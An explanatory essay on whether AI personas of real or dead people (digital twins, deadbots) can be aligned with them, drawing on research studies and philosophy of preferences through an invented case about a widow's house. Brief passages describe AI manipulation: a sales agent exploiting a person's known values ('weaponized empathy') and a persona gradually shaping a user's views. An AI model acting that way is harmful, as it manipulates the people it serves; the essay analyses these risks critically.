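# Can a simulated persona be aligned with the person it imitates?

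## What does it mean to align a persona with a real person?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write like a particular person. Researchers use them to predict how individual survey respondents would answer new questions, and developers are working on agents that would reply to messages or attend meetings as a given employee. According to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*, several start-ups also sell conversations with simulations of the dead, made from posts, emails, recordings and photographs. A simulation may closely resemble a person without serving that person.

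The *original* is the real person, and the *persona* is the simulated character that speaks or decides as the original. A *host system*, meaning a language model with its training and instructions, produces the persona reply by reply. The *operator* is the company or person who runs the host system and sets its instructions. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes similar roles. It defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from one individual's data and simulates that individual's behaviour in new situations. The paper calls the original the "target" and adds a creator, who builds the model, and an interactor, who talks to it or plays against it. One person can fill several roles, as when somebody has a model of herself answer her email. A language model that answers as one real individual would is more commonly called a *digital twin*, and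 a persona of someone who has died is called a *deadbot*.

*Fidelity* is how closely the persona's answers and choices match those of the original. *Alignment with the original* means that the persona's conduct serves the original's values and respects her wishes, whether or not it resembles hers. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier studies of digital twins measured "alignment" as how far a model's survey answers and game choices mirror the human's, which is fidelity as defined here.

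In AI research more broadly, "alignment" concerns what a system is trying to do. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys apples for someone, not knowing that they prefer oranges, is still aligned in this sense, because the definition covers motives but not knowledge. Christiano allowed that a broader definition, which also requires the assistant to be right about what the person wants, would be defensible. Personas need the broader definition, because a person who has died cannot correct a persona's mistakes about what they wanted, as a living employer could correct an assistant's.

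### How a persona is made

The simplest method is to put text about the real person into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers, without changing the model itself. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They put each transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate the interviewee. Survey answers can be used in the same way.

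When an archive of messages is long, builders often use retrieval, in which software searches the archive for passages that resemble the current conversation and adds only those to the prompt. *Who are you?* describes a persona that its lead author built of himself this way, from 434,085 messages sent and received between 2013 and 2024. At each turn, the system fetched the 50 most similar chunks and combined them with his personality test scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The prompt was about 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and about 25,000 of those came from old messages. He had written only 39% of the messages in the archive, so the persona was based partly on his correspondents' words.

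Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the imitated person's own words. In *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026), each training example contains an interview question and facts such as the participant's age, paired with the participant's answer, which is marked up to show the timing of the speech.

The choice of method affects what the persona gets right. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on one volunteer's archive of more than ten years of private messages, with seven of the volunteer's acquaintances as judges. Fine-tuning was best at matching the tone of everyday chat, while retrieval was better at matching opinions and preferences. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in the right manner, while the retrieval version named *The Lord of the Rings* in less characteristic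 wording. The evidence is thin because it comes from one volunteer, but it suggests that the method that best matches how a person talks may not be the one that best matches their views. Some builders use both, as in *IMPersona* (2025), which combines fine-tuning with a memory of past messages.

A persona can also be built from very little material. Jed Brubaker, who studies deadbots at the University of Colorado Boulder, told CBS News that a single prompt on a free ChatGPT account gives a reasonable though thin representation of a dead relative. That material comes from the family's memories, not from the person being imitated. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin, however much data it uses, a lossy representation by design, since no set of inputs captures a whole person.

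### Four aims that come apart

Someone who asks for a persona may want it to say what the person it imitates would say, to contain an accurate account of what that person values, or to act as that person would want. They may also want it to obey the person's wishes about the persona itself, including whether it may exist, who may talk to it, and when it must stop. A persona can meet any one of these aims without meeting the others.

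Most technical work pursues the first. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as taking a person's history and a new stimulus and producing a reply as close as possible to the one the person really gave. It breaks success down into opinions, memory, reasoning, vocabulary, tone and syntax. The score doesn't measure whether the reply helps the person, and a faithful imitation can harm them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give the example of a chess player who prepares for a tournament by practising against a model of a future opponent. The more faithfully the model reproduces the opponent's weaknesses, the greater the opponent's disadvantage.

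Sounding like someone is also weak evidence of sharing their values. Wellyanto and colleagues asked groups of three friends to play a guessing game by text, in which one player imitated another and the third had to tell which was which. Afterwards, most groups explained their guesses by word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability. They rarely mentioned values, so a persona could do well in such a game without sharing the person's convictions. However, the players were discussing invented emergencies, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and another topic might have made values more prominent.

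Pleasing a person and speaking as that person can call for opposite behaviour. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, point out that someone may write long, discursive emails yet prefer short answers from an AI. A persona of her should therefore be wordy, while an assistant to her should be brief. Wellyanto and colleagues make the same distinction, calling agents "personalized" when they are tools fitted to a user and "personal" when they replicate the user.

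An accurate account of someone's values also doesn't guarantee good treatment. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted with a chatbot for a month. The study then separately examined how well AI could extract their values from the chats, answer as they would, and explain its account of their values to them. Thirteen of the 20 ended up convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun, Su and Wang took this partly as a warning, and they use the term "weaponized empathy" for a system that identifies a person's values correctly but does not serve that person's welfare. An example would be a sales agent that correctly works out how much a man values loyalty and uses this to keep him from cancelling a contract.

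A persona may be able to act for someone without sounding like them at all. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for small groups that write down their opinions on a political question and receive a draft consensus statement. If ω is the final decision and Q(ω) its payoff to the participants, the persona represents the person well when the expected value of Q(ω) is about the same whichever of the two takes part, across all the decision procedures and payoffs under consideration. A digital clone instead satisfies π(u|x) = π\*(u|x) for every utterance u and situation x, where π(u|x) is the probability that the persona makes utterance u in situation x and π\*(u|x) is the same probability for the person. This is too strict a test of representation because much of an utterance, such as its phrasing,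 makes no difference to what the group decides. It is also too weak, because looking at replies one by one misses how small discrepancies compound over several rounds.

This definition tests the persona's results rather than its words, which is progress, but it checks whether those results match what the person would get herself, not whether they serve her interests. Suppose she argues badly and usually ends up with a decision she dislikes. If a persona got her a better decision, any measure that penalizes better results as well as worse ones would score it as a worse representative.

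Obeying a person's wishes about the persona is separate from sharing her values or benefiting her. *AI Automatons* (2025) observes that poor simulations raise concerns about misrepresentation, and that very good ones raise other concerns, particularly when people have little control over whether and how they are simulated. If someone has forbidden any persona of herself, a system that speaks in her voice disobeys her even if it shares her values and benefits her, while a system that declines to speak as her obeys her but does nothing else for her.

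### An invented case: Ruth's house

In an invented case, Ruth, a retired teacher, has died and left ten years of messages and a two-hour interview about her life. She said the family should never sell the house, but she twice began to sell it. She also told her sister that no machine should speak as her. A company has made a persona from the messages and the interview, and Ruth's children now ask it whether to sell the house.

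If the persona is meant to say what Ruth would have said, it should probably answer "never", since that was her stated view. Her values are less clear. The two attempted sales may mean that she needed money, that she cared about something the house stood for and thought for a while that she could have it elsewhere, or that she changed her mind and then changed it back. To act as she would want, the persona might first have to ask the children about their circumstances, but to obey what she told her sister, it would have to say nothing. If she told her sister this aloud, it may not appear in the messages or the interview, so the company could have used all of that material and still missed her one wish about its product.

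### Four conditions

Four conditions would have to hold before anyone could meaningfully call Ruth's persona aligned with Ruth:

1. There is a fact about what she wants.
2. The persona tracks that fact in situations that the data do not cover.
3. The host system acts on it, and not on someone else's goals.
4. People can find the persona's errors and correct them.

A persona can be right about Ruth's values only if there is a fact about what they are, and there may not be one. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those that a person's choices show), ideal preferences, interests and values as different things an AI might be aligned with. These may conflict in Ruth's case, since her instruction was to keep the house but her choices twice pointed towards selling. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues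 that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to someone but a poor final target for alignment. On that view, there may be a fact about Ruth's values even where her stated and revealed preferences clash. But she may simply have been torn, in which case there is no fact that could make a persona's firm answer right.

A persona tracks Ruth only if it would have answered differently had she wanted something different. If it advised keeping the house because people of her age and background usually keep theirs, it could be right by luck. Its answers must also depend on what she wants in situations she never faced, such as a flooded cellar or a grandchild's medical bills. Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys improved a model's predictions of people's attitudes but not of their choices in economic games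 with real money at stake, so interviewing or surveying Ruth may not help a persona predict whether she would sell.

Even if the persona tracks Ruth's wishes, what the host system does with them depends on its training and on the operator's instructions, which sit in the same prompt as her words. Those instructions can change a persona unintentionally. In *Who are you?*, one of the author's friends found it suspicious that the persona never answered an insult, because the real man would have pushed back. The researchers observed that their prompt told the model to stay on topic, which may have discouraged disagreement. A commercial operator may have stronger reasons to shape the character. CBS News describes one company that charges $24 a month for avatars of the dead, and a company that charges this way earns more the longer a family keeps talking. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*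 (2024) asks whose preferences, goals or well-being an AI should serve, the user's alone or other people's as well. For Ruth's persona, the candidates include the children who use it, the company that runs it and Ruth herself.

A persona could match Ruth exactly even if nobody were able to check it, so correction is not part of alignment itself. But correction is needed to justify the claim that the persona is aligned, and to keep that claim true. Without it, nobody would have grounds to rely on the persona, and nobody would notice if the operator replaced the underlying model and the new one got Ruth wrong.

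None of the four conditions requires resemblance, so a persona that spoke in flat, impersonal prose could meet them all. Resemblance matters when the person wanted to be heard in her own voice. It also matters as evidence, because a persona that can't reproduce Ruth's known answers is unlikely to be right about questions she never answered.

### Living, incapacitated and dead originals

A living person can read what their persona wrote and object to it. Shang and colleagues had 20 employees of one organisation review AI-written profiles of how they communicate, with each rating linked to excerpts from their own meetings and chats. The excerpts helped participants spot mistakes in the profiles, but also led them to revise their ratings of themselves, so what counts as an error can change during the review. Checking everything a persona writes may also be impractical. People want personas partly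 because they can answer more messages than one person could, and someone who read every reply would lose the time saved. The system running the persona is no more trustworthy when the person is alive, but a living person who discovers a problem can complain or leave if she has some control over the persona.

The first condition matters more when the person loses capacity. Someone with dementia may express wishes that contradict what she said ten years earlier, and it is then unclear which wishes the persona should track. The task of correcting the persona passes to a surrogate, the person who makes decisions on her behalf. Imitating her faithfully can also become a problem. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* describes a digital twin that aims to reflect the speaker's cognitive characteristics as well as her style. If the recordings date from a period of cognitive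 decline, a faithful twin would reproduce that decline, and few people would want their decisions made that way.

Every condition is harder to meet after the person dies, even setting aside the dispute over whether the wishes of the dead still bind anyone. The record stops while the world keeps changing, so it leaves more and more questions unanswered, and it is doubtful that the person ever had a view on some of them. She also cannot withdraw from a service that uses her badly. Her family can catch some mistakes. In Colorado research reported by CBS News, bereaved participants wanted to stop when a deadbot used an endearment, such as "champ", that their relative would not have used. Ruth's children would probably notice a slip like that, but they have no comparable way to catch a mistake about whether she would have sold the house after the cellar flooded, because none of them ever heard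 her say.

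## Which of a person's values should the persona take as its goal?

Calling the persona's advice about the flooded house a mistake requires a standard for what would make it right. That standard could be what Ruth said, what she did, which of her own wishes she approved of, or what she would have wanted with better information. Philosophers or economists have defended each of these standards, and they can lead to different advice.

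A few more invented details show the differences. A year after Ruth's death, the cellar floods. Repairs would use up most of the savings she left, and a buyer has made a fair offer for the house. Ruth said "never sell" in her interview. Her messages show that she tried to sell the house twice, first when the roof needed replacing and again after her husband died, and withdrew it both times. After the second attempt, she wrote to a former colleague that she wished she cared less about the place.

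### What she said and what she did

*Stated preferences* are what a person says she wants. If the persona takes Ruth's stated preferences as its goal, it will tell her children to keep the house. The advantages are that Ruth chose the words herself, her children can read them, and an operator who wanted a different answer would have to contradict the transcript.

But what people ask for depends on what they believe. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim for, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't gotten him what he wanted. Ruth's "never" resembles Fred's request if she assumed that the house would stay dry and affordable, but not if she meant that the family should keep it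 no matter what happened. The interviewer didn't ask which she meant.

Ruth's *revealed preferences*, the ones her choices show, are harder to read. In standard economic theory, someone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if she were maximising a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. Real people are less consistent, so AI researchers usually allow for some randomness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the most common model, Boltzmann rationality:

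P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With only two options, the model implies:

P(sell) / P(keep) = exp(β(E[U(sell)] − E[U(keep)]))

Ruth twice decided to sell and twice decided to keep. If she really chose each option half the time, the ratio is 1, so either β is zero, meaning she chose at random, or the two options have the same utility, meaning she didn't mind which she chose. Neither seems to describe Ruth, who cared a great deal about both the house and paying her bills.

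*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses the term "preferential gap" for a pair of options that a person neither ranks nor finds equally good. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Adding a small bonus to one option helps distinguish a gap from indifference. If Ruth had been indifferent, an extra thousand pounds from the buyer would have decided the matter, but if she was torn, it would probably have changed nothing. Giving each option a single utility number can't represent the second case, because raising one of two equal numbers means she prefers that option.

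A richer model could let Ruth's utilities depend on her finances. Her attempts to sell would then count in favour of selling now, since the flood has put the family under similar pressure. But a person's choices may also fail to reveal reasons that lie in the past. Suppose Ruth had promised her husband to keep the house. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that many AI systems represent a goal as a sum of separate scores for each moment, and that such a sum can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because nothing about the house today shows whether Ruth made one. Even with a better model, it is hard to find the values that explain someone's behaviour.

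### The wishes she endorsed

People also have desires about their desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, called these *second-order desires* and thought only humans could form them. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wants to be rid of that craving has one desire of each order. Among second-order desires, Frankfurt singled out *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. In his example, a doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients but doesn't want to act on it.

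Having a persona pursue only the desires a person endorses is a principled way to leave out weakness of will. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug but wants his desire to abstain to win. His choices reveal a preference for the drug, so a faithful imitation of him would relapse, but a persona that pursued the desires he endorsed would help him abstain. This method gives no guidance for Frankfurt's other addict, the "wanton". *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university teaching page, explains that the wanton forms no second-order volition either for taking the drug or for abstaining. Most people are probably like this about many of their everyday wants, so a persona with this goal would often have no endorsed desire to pursue.

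In Ruth's case the method might favour selling, since she told her colleague that she wished she could care less about the house. But she may have meant that she wanted to stop basing her decisions on her attachment, or only that she found it painful. If she only found it painful, she might still want the persona to take it into account, just as a woman can wish she missed her husband less without wanting anyone to act as though she didn't miss him.

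It is also unclear why the higher-order wish should win. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and being about a desire gives it no special authority. A man whose upbringing made him ashamed of loving other men may sincerely want to be rid of that love, but few people would say that a persona serves him by adopting that wish as its goal. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly. That helps with the ashamed man if he is divided, but it doesn't settle what to do about Ruth, who seems to have been divided too.

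### What she would have wanted with better information

*Idealised preferences* are what a person would want if she were better informed and reasoning well. The best-known version is Railton's account of what is good for someone, in *Moral Realism* (1986). For an actual person, A, Railton imagines A+, the same person with full knowledge of himself and his situation, unlimited imagination and no errors in reasoning about means and ends. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

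Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, because the two may be quite different. For example, Lonnie-Plus doesn't want more information, since he already has all of it, but he might well want Lonnie to seek some.

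Railton held that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because the adviser approves of them. These facts also explain why the adviser would give that advice. The persona would therefore need the facts that an all-knowing Ruth would rely on, such as how often the cellar is likely to flood and what the house did for her, but nobody would have to simulate that Ruth.

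However, what is good for someone is not the same as what she values. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that theories of this kind usually exclude some of a person's desires, even well-informed ones, from her own good, partly to allow for deliberate self-sacrifice. Ruth may have wanted her grandchildren to have the money even at her own expense. Because she is dead, her children's decision about the house can no longer affect her comfort, and most of what it can still serve is what she wanted for other people and things. The adviser would have to speak for those concerns as well as for her own good.

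Idealisation can also remove the value that someone hoped to protect. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him. Brandt thought he should ask what he would prefer after "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. This might extinguish his aversion to leaving Harvard, and Ruth's attachment to her house might not survive it either. If a persona advised selling on those grounds, it would be serving a woman who no longer loved the house, and her children might reasonably doubt that it was serving their mother.

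Yudkowsky's essay offers a way to limit this. He proposed extrapolating the wishes of humankind as a whole, and according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he regarded the proposal as obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. But three of its measures also apply to a single person. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. Ruth's wishes are fairly muddled, since she wanted to sell the house when she had it and to keep it when she was about to lose it.

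Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should stop extrapolating a friend's wishes once the friend would no longer readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky made a partial exception for very powerful AI, which might have to refuse a fatal wish, but present language models seem closer to the fallible human helper. The limit is easy to apply with a living person because she can object. Once Ruth has died, the persona would have to predict her objection using the same model that produced the advice, so an error in the model could affect both.

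### Could anyone be that well informed?

In articles published in 1994 and 1995, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether a fully informed adviser is possible. To say which of her possible lives is best for her, a person must know what each would be like to live, and some of that knowledge seems to come only from living it. But if the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones could change how she experienced the later ones. Sobel recalls in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that he used the example of a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, someone would need to experience each as a person who had never kissed anyone, which she can do only once.

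Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, points out that the adviser may then reach different verdicts after different lives. After decades in a convent she might think a business career shallow, but after decades in business she might think it better than the convent. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Sobel and Rosati both object that to compare the lives fairly, the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, but seeing an event from one of them rules out seeing it from the other. A rule could combine the verdicts, but choosing the rule would require a standard of what makes a life good, which the adviser was supposed to supply.

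Railton had anticipated some of this. He allowed that several sets of wants might tie for best, which would make a person's good plural but not meaningless. He also suggested reaching the fully informed adviser, A+, in small steps. People often know how a person's desires would change if she learned one more fact, so a long series of such changes might lead to A+. He admitted that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, but in the case of the first kiss it does.

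Other replies lower the standard the adviser must meet. Gwern rejects the requirement that the adviser never err, because no one could meet it under any ethical theory. The same post describes a 2006 thesis by Stephen Campbell, who proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. It also describes a dissertation by Anton Tupa, who argued that an adviser could judge a life from facts about it without adopting the point of view of the person living it.

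These replies are more convincing for a persona than for a general theory of well-being, because a persona rarely has to rank whole lives. Ruth's persona has to compare selling one house with keeping it, and Ruth had lived in that house, paid for it and twice imagined leaving it. The objection matters more when the choice would change the person making it. If a young woman's persona were asked whether she should become a nun, no amount of her old email would show which of her two possible future selves has the better claim to judge.

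### Why should the adviser's wishes count?

Even if a fully informed Ruth were possible, the actual Ruth might not care what that other Ruth thought. Rosati argued that a person could reject the wishes of her fully informed self on the ground that this self isn't really her. Shemmer gives the example of a labourer with little education whose idealised self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well.

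Railton's version answers this by having the adviser say what she would want her actual self to want, but Shemmer shows that this isn't enough. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but for John's own sake. An idealised self could likewise want things of the actual self for her own sake. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent makes the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the adviser was supposed to define.

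Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable, and that someone the actual person has good reason to trust could in principle see why she should accept it. He imagines an idealised self who converts to a religion when the evidence permits conversion but doesn't require it. The convert may want his actual self to convert too, but the actual self still has no reason to. On this test, "sell, because the repairs would leave your grandchildren with nothing" passes if Ruth cared about her grandchildren's security, but "sell, because a wiser you would have outgrown the house" probably fails.

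The circularity is also less serious for a persona than for a philosophical theory. A theory can't explain what "good for someone" means by using that notion, but a persona only has to give good advice, so its builders can rely on an ordinary understanding of care. Rosati conceded that an adviser can have authority if her point of view addresses the concerns that made the person look for advice. Ruth's two attempts to sell suggest what those concerns might have been.

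David Enoch raised another challenge in a 2005 article, which Sobel sets out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. It makes sense to change a watch's battery before relying on it, because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a weak battery would be no defect. Similarly, if Ruth's desires are what make something good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them first. *On the limits of idealized values* makes explicit the assumption that, in the type of view at issue, something is valuable for a person *because* her idealised self would favour it, and her idealised self isn't detecting a value that was already there.

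Sobel replied that information shows a person what she is choosing. Someone deciding which ice cream she likes best cleans her palate between flavours so that she can taste each one as it is, without assuming that there is a right answer apart from her liking. In the same way, a desire that rests on a false picture is in a sense a desire for something else. This seems to be the best defence of idealisation, and it also limits what a persona may do. It justifies telling the persona about the flood and letting that affect the advice, but not making Ruth calmer, more rational about houses in general, or more like the person her children wish she had been.

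Some philosophers don't use idealised desires at all. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) mentions Lin, who argues that an account of welfare doesn't need them. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, relies on what a person already wants for its own sake and uses information only to find the means. Hubin's approach would let the persona recommend selling the house and renting a large cottage every summer if Ruth wanted the house so that the family would have somewhere to gather, but not if she wanted that particular house.

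### Preferences that take shape when someone asks

All of these goals assume that the person has preferences before anyone asks about them. In experiments published from 1971 onwards, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence against this. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play. But many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, so their answers didn't come from one fixed ranking. A common explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning it.

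Ruth may have faced both kinds of question. An interviewer asking what should happen to the family home might prompt her to think about her family, while an estate agent asking what price she would accept might prompt her to think about money. Her "never" and her two attempts to sell could both have been sincere. If so, the persona might give her children one answer when they ask whether they should sell and another when they ask what offer they should take, and a perfect copy of her would have the same problem.

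The experiments don't show that everything a person cares about is this unstable. They used unfamiliar gambles in which nobody had a long-standing interest, whereas Ruth had loved her house for decades. But she may not have settled how much the house mattered compared with other things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers a model called "Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide", in which a person first judges the options by each value that matters to her, then weighs those judgments against one another where she can, and finally chooses. A persona might know from Ruth's messages that she would see selling as disloyal and keeping a house she couldn't afford as irresponsible. But Ruth might not yet have worked out how she would weigh disloyalty against irresponsibility after a flood.

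Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that a person can't forever try to match the self she would become in ideal conditions, and sometimes has to make herself into someone by choosing. If that is right, some questions about what Ruth wanted have no answer, because she died before making the choices that would have settled them. The persona can still answer them, but each answer would be a new decision that Ruth never made.

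A persona can influence the preferences of the person it imitates if that person is still alive. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system which aims only to satisfy expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting someone's agency from shaping what she wants. Suppose a woman lets a persona draft her replies for a year and gradually stops correcting it. The persona may have learned her views, or her views may have drifted towards the persona's, and the number of corrections would fall in either case.

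### Serving reasons, or filling a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against using preferences as the target, partly because a preference contains so little information. It only ranks options, whether by what someone would choose, what she enjoys or what she judges best overall, and doesn't include her reasons. Those reasons usually involve ideas such as loyalty, beauty or health, which both describe a thing and judge it. A persona given only the fact that Ruth preferred keeping the house to selling it can't predict what she would say about renting it out. Given her reason, such as loyalty to her husband or wanting somewhere for the family to gather, it could at least begin to work out her answer.

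The paper proposes that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social role rather than match preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general assistant, for example, should meet the ideal of a good assistant. There is no agreed ideal for a persona, but existing roles suggest candidates. An executor carries out written instructions, a spokesperson reports someone's position without adding to it, and a family friend says what she thinks the person would have wanted and admits when she doesn't know. Given the same record, the executor might say that Ruth forbade selling the house, while the friend might say that Ruth would never have wanted it to ruin anyone.

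Roles help because they limit what a persona may do even when nobody knows what the person it imitates preferred. A spokesperson, for example, shouldn't invent a position, however plausible. But a role doesn't remove the need to choose among Ruth's values, since a good friend of Ruth's still has to decide whether "never" should count for more than the message to the colleague. Another problem is that Ruth can't take part in the negotiation, so her children and the company could agree on a standard that suits them both, such as a persona that always reassures the family, and call it her role.

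### Values that change over a life

Ruth's wishes may also have conflicted because she changed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether a man who longed to be a poet when he was young has any reason to write poetry now that he no longer cares. His wish had not depended on whether he would keep having it. Most people still feel free to drop such ambitions, which suggests that a later self may overrule an earlier one. Another of Parfit's examples supports following the earlier self's wishes. A young Russian nobleman means to give his future estates to the peasants but fears that age will make him selfish. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. If he does beg her, it is hard to say that she would serve her husband by giving in.

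Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats such decisions somewhat like group decisions. The value of an option is a weighted average of the values that a person's past, present and future selves give it:

U(a) = Σₜ wₜUₜ(a)

Uₜ(a) is the value that the self at time t gives to option a, and wₜ is the weight of that self. The formula makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it, because the result depends on the weights. When a persona has a large archive, the contents of the archive determine some of the weights without anyone choosing them. If Ruth sent most of her messages in the two years after her husband died, a system that retrieves passages from her archive will draw on those years more than on others, though she might have thought she was least herself then.

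An average may also be the wrong way to combine what a person values at different times. *Well-Being and Time* argues that the value of a stretch of life depends on how its events are related, so it isn't the sum of the value of each moment. A life that rises from early hardship can be better than one that declines from early success, even if their moments add up to the same total. If the same is true of what people value, Ruth's last decision to keep the house might matter more than her earlier attempts to sell, because she made it after trying the alternative. That decision would matter much less if she kept the house only because the buyer pulled out.

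Sometimes choosing an option changes what a person prefers. A woman who moves to the city may come to prefer it, though she would have kept preferring the village had she stayed. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers letting preferences break the tie, but finds that this only raises the question of which preference should break it. The article also argues that incoherence threatens any view on which desires determine what is good for someone while preferences determine what is better for her. A persona that advises someone for years will meet this problem repeatedly, since taking its advice will change her. Dementia is perhaps the most common way for values to change late in life, and a person who has it may no longer be able to compare her earlier and later wishes.

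### Weakness, prejudice and error

A persona meant to show what Ruth was like should include her faults to be accurate. One that decides for her has much less reason to repeat them. Errors of fact are the easiest to deal with, because she would usually have wanted someone to correct them. Weakness of will is harder, since an outsider may mistake a change of mind for weakness. Ruth's children might say that she lost her nerve each time she withdrew the house from sale, or each time she put it up. Without evidence that she regretted one or the other, the persona cannot tell which was the lapse.

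A prejudiced person's desires can conflict with his own moral beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Fred who wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated less, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve wouldn't help Fred, and adds that his own ethics would forbid him from doing it anyway.

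Suppose Ruth had told a friend that she would never sell to a Muslim family. If she was ashamed of the remark, or if it clashed with convictions that mattered more to her, her own values give the persona a reason to ignore it. But she may have meant it, and would have still meant it if she had known all the facts. Railton accepted that some people's objective interests might include things that others find repulsive, and thought it more honest to call those things morally wrong than to pretend that nobody could benefit from them. The persona should refuse to turn buyers away for being Muslim because of what that would do to the family, and nobody should claim that Ruth would secretly have agreed.

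### What could justify a choice

The strongest justification for using one of these goals is that the person being imitated chose it. Yudkowsky suggested that an extrapolation should include only the desires that the person would want included, and she can say much about this while she is alive. One woman might ask her family to take her at her word, while another might tell them to do whatever suits them when the time comes, regardless of what she used to say. Such instructions also need interpretation and could rest on mistakes, but they at least address which of her values the persona should take as its goal.

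When there are no instructions, the choice can depend on what the persona is for. If the children want to know what Ruth thought, the persona should keep to her own words, including where they conflict. If they want advice, it makes more sense to start from her reasons and correct her factual mistakes, stopping where she would probably have objected. A persona with the power to sign the contract would need far stronger evidence. Yudkowsky held that an uncertain extrapolation should carry more weight as a warning than as an instruction to do something specific. That favours caution about selling the house, which the family couldn't easily undo, but it isn't decisive, because savings spent on repairs would be just as hard to recover.

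Given the evidence Ruth left, the most defensible advice gives no verdict. The persona could tell her children that she asked them never to sell, that she twice tried to sell in hard times, and that she sometimes wished she cared less. It could add that nothing she left behind shows whether she would have spent the family's savings on the house, a question the interviewer could have asked her.

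## Can a person's values be worked out from what they said and did?

A persona that advises Ruth's children has to use her messages and interview, which record some of what she said and did, to infer what she wanted. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented methods for doing this in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

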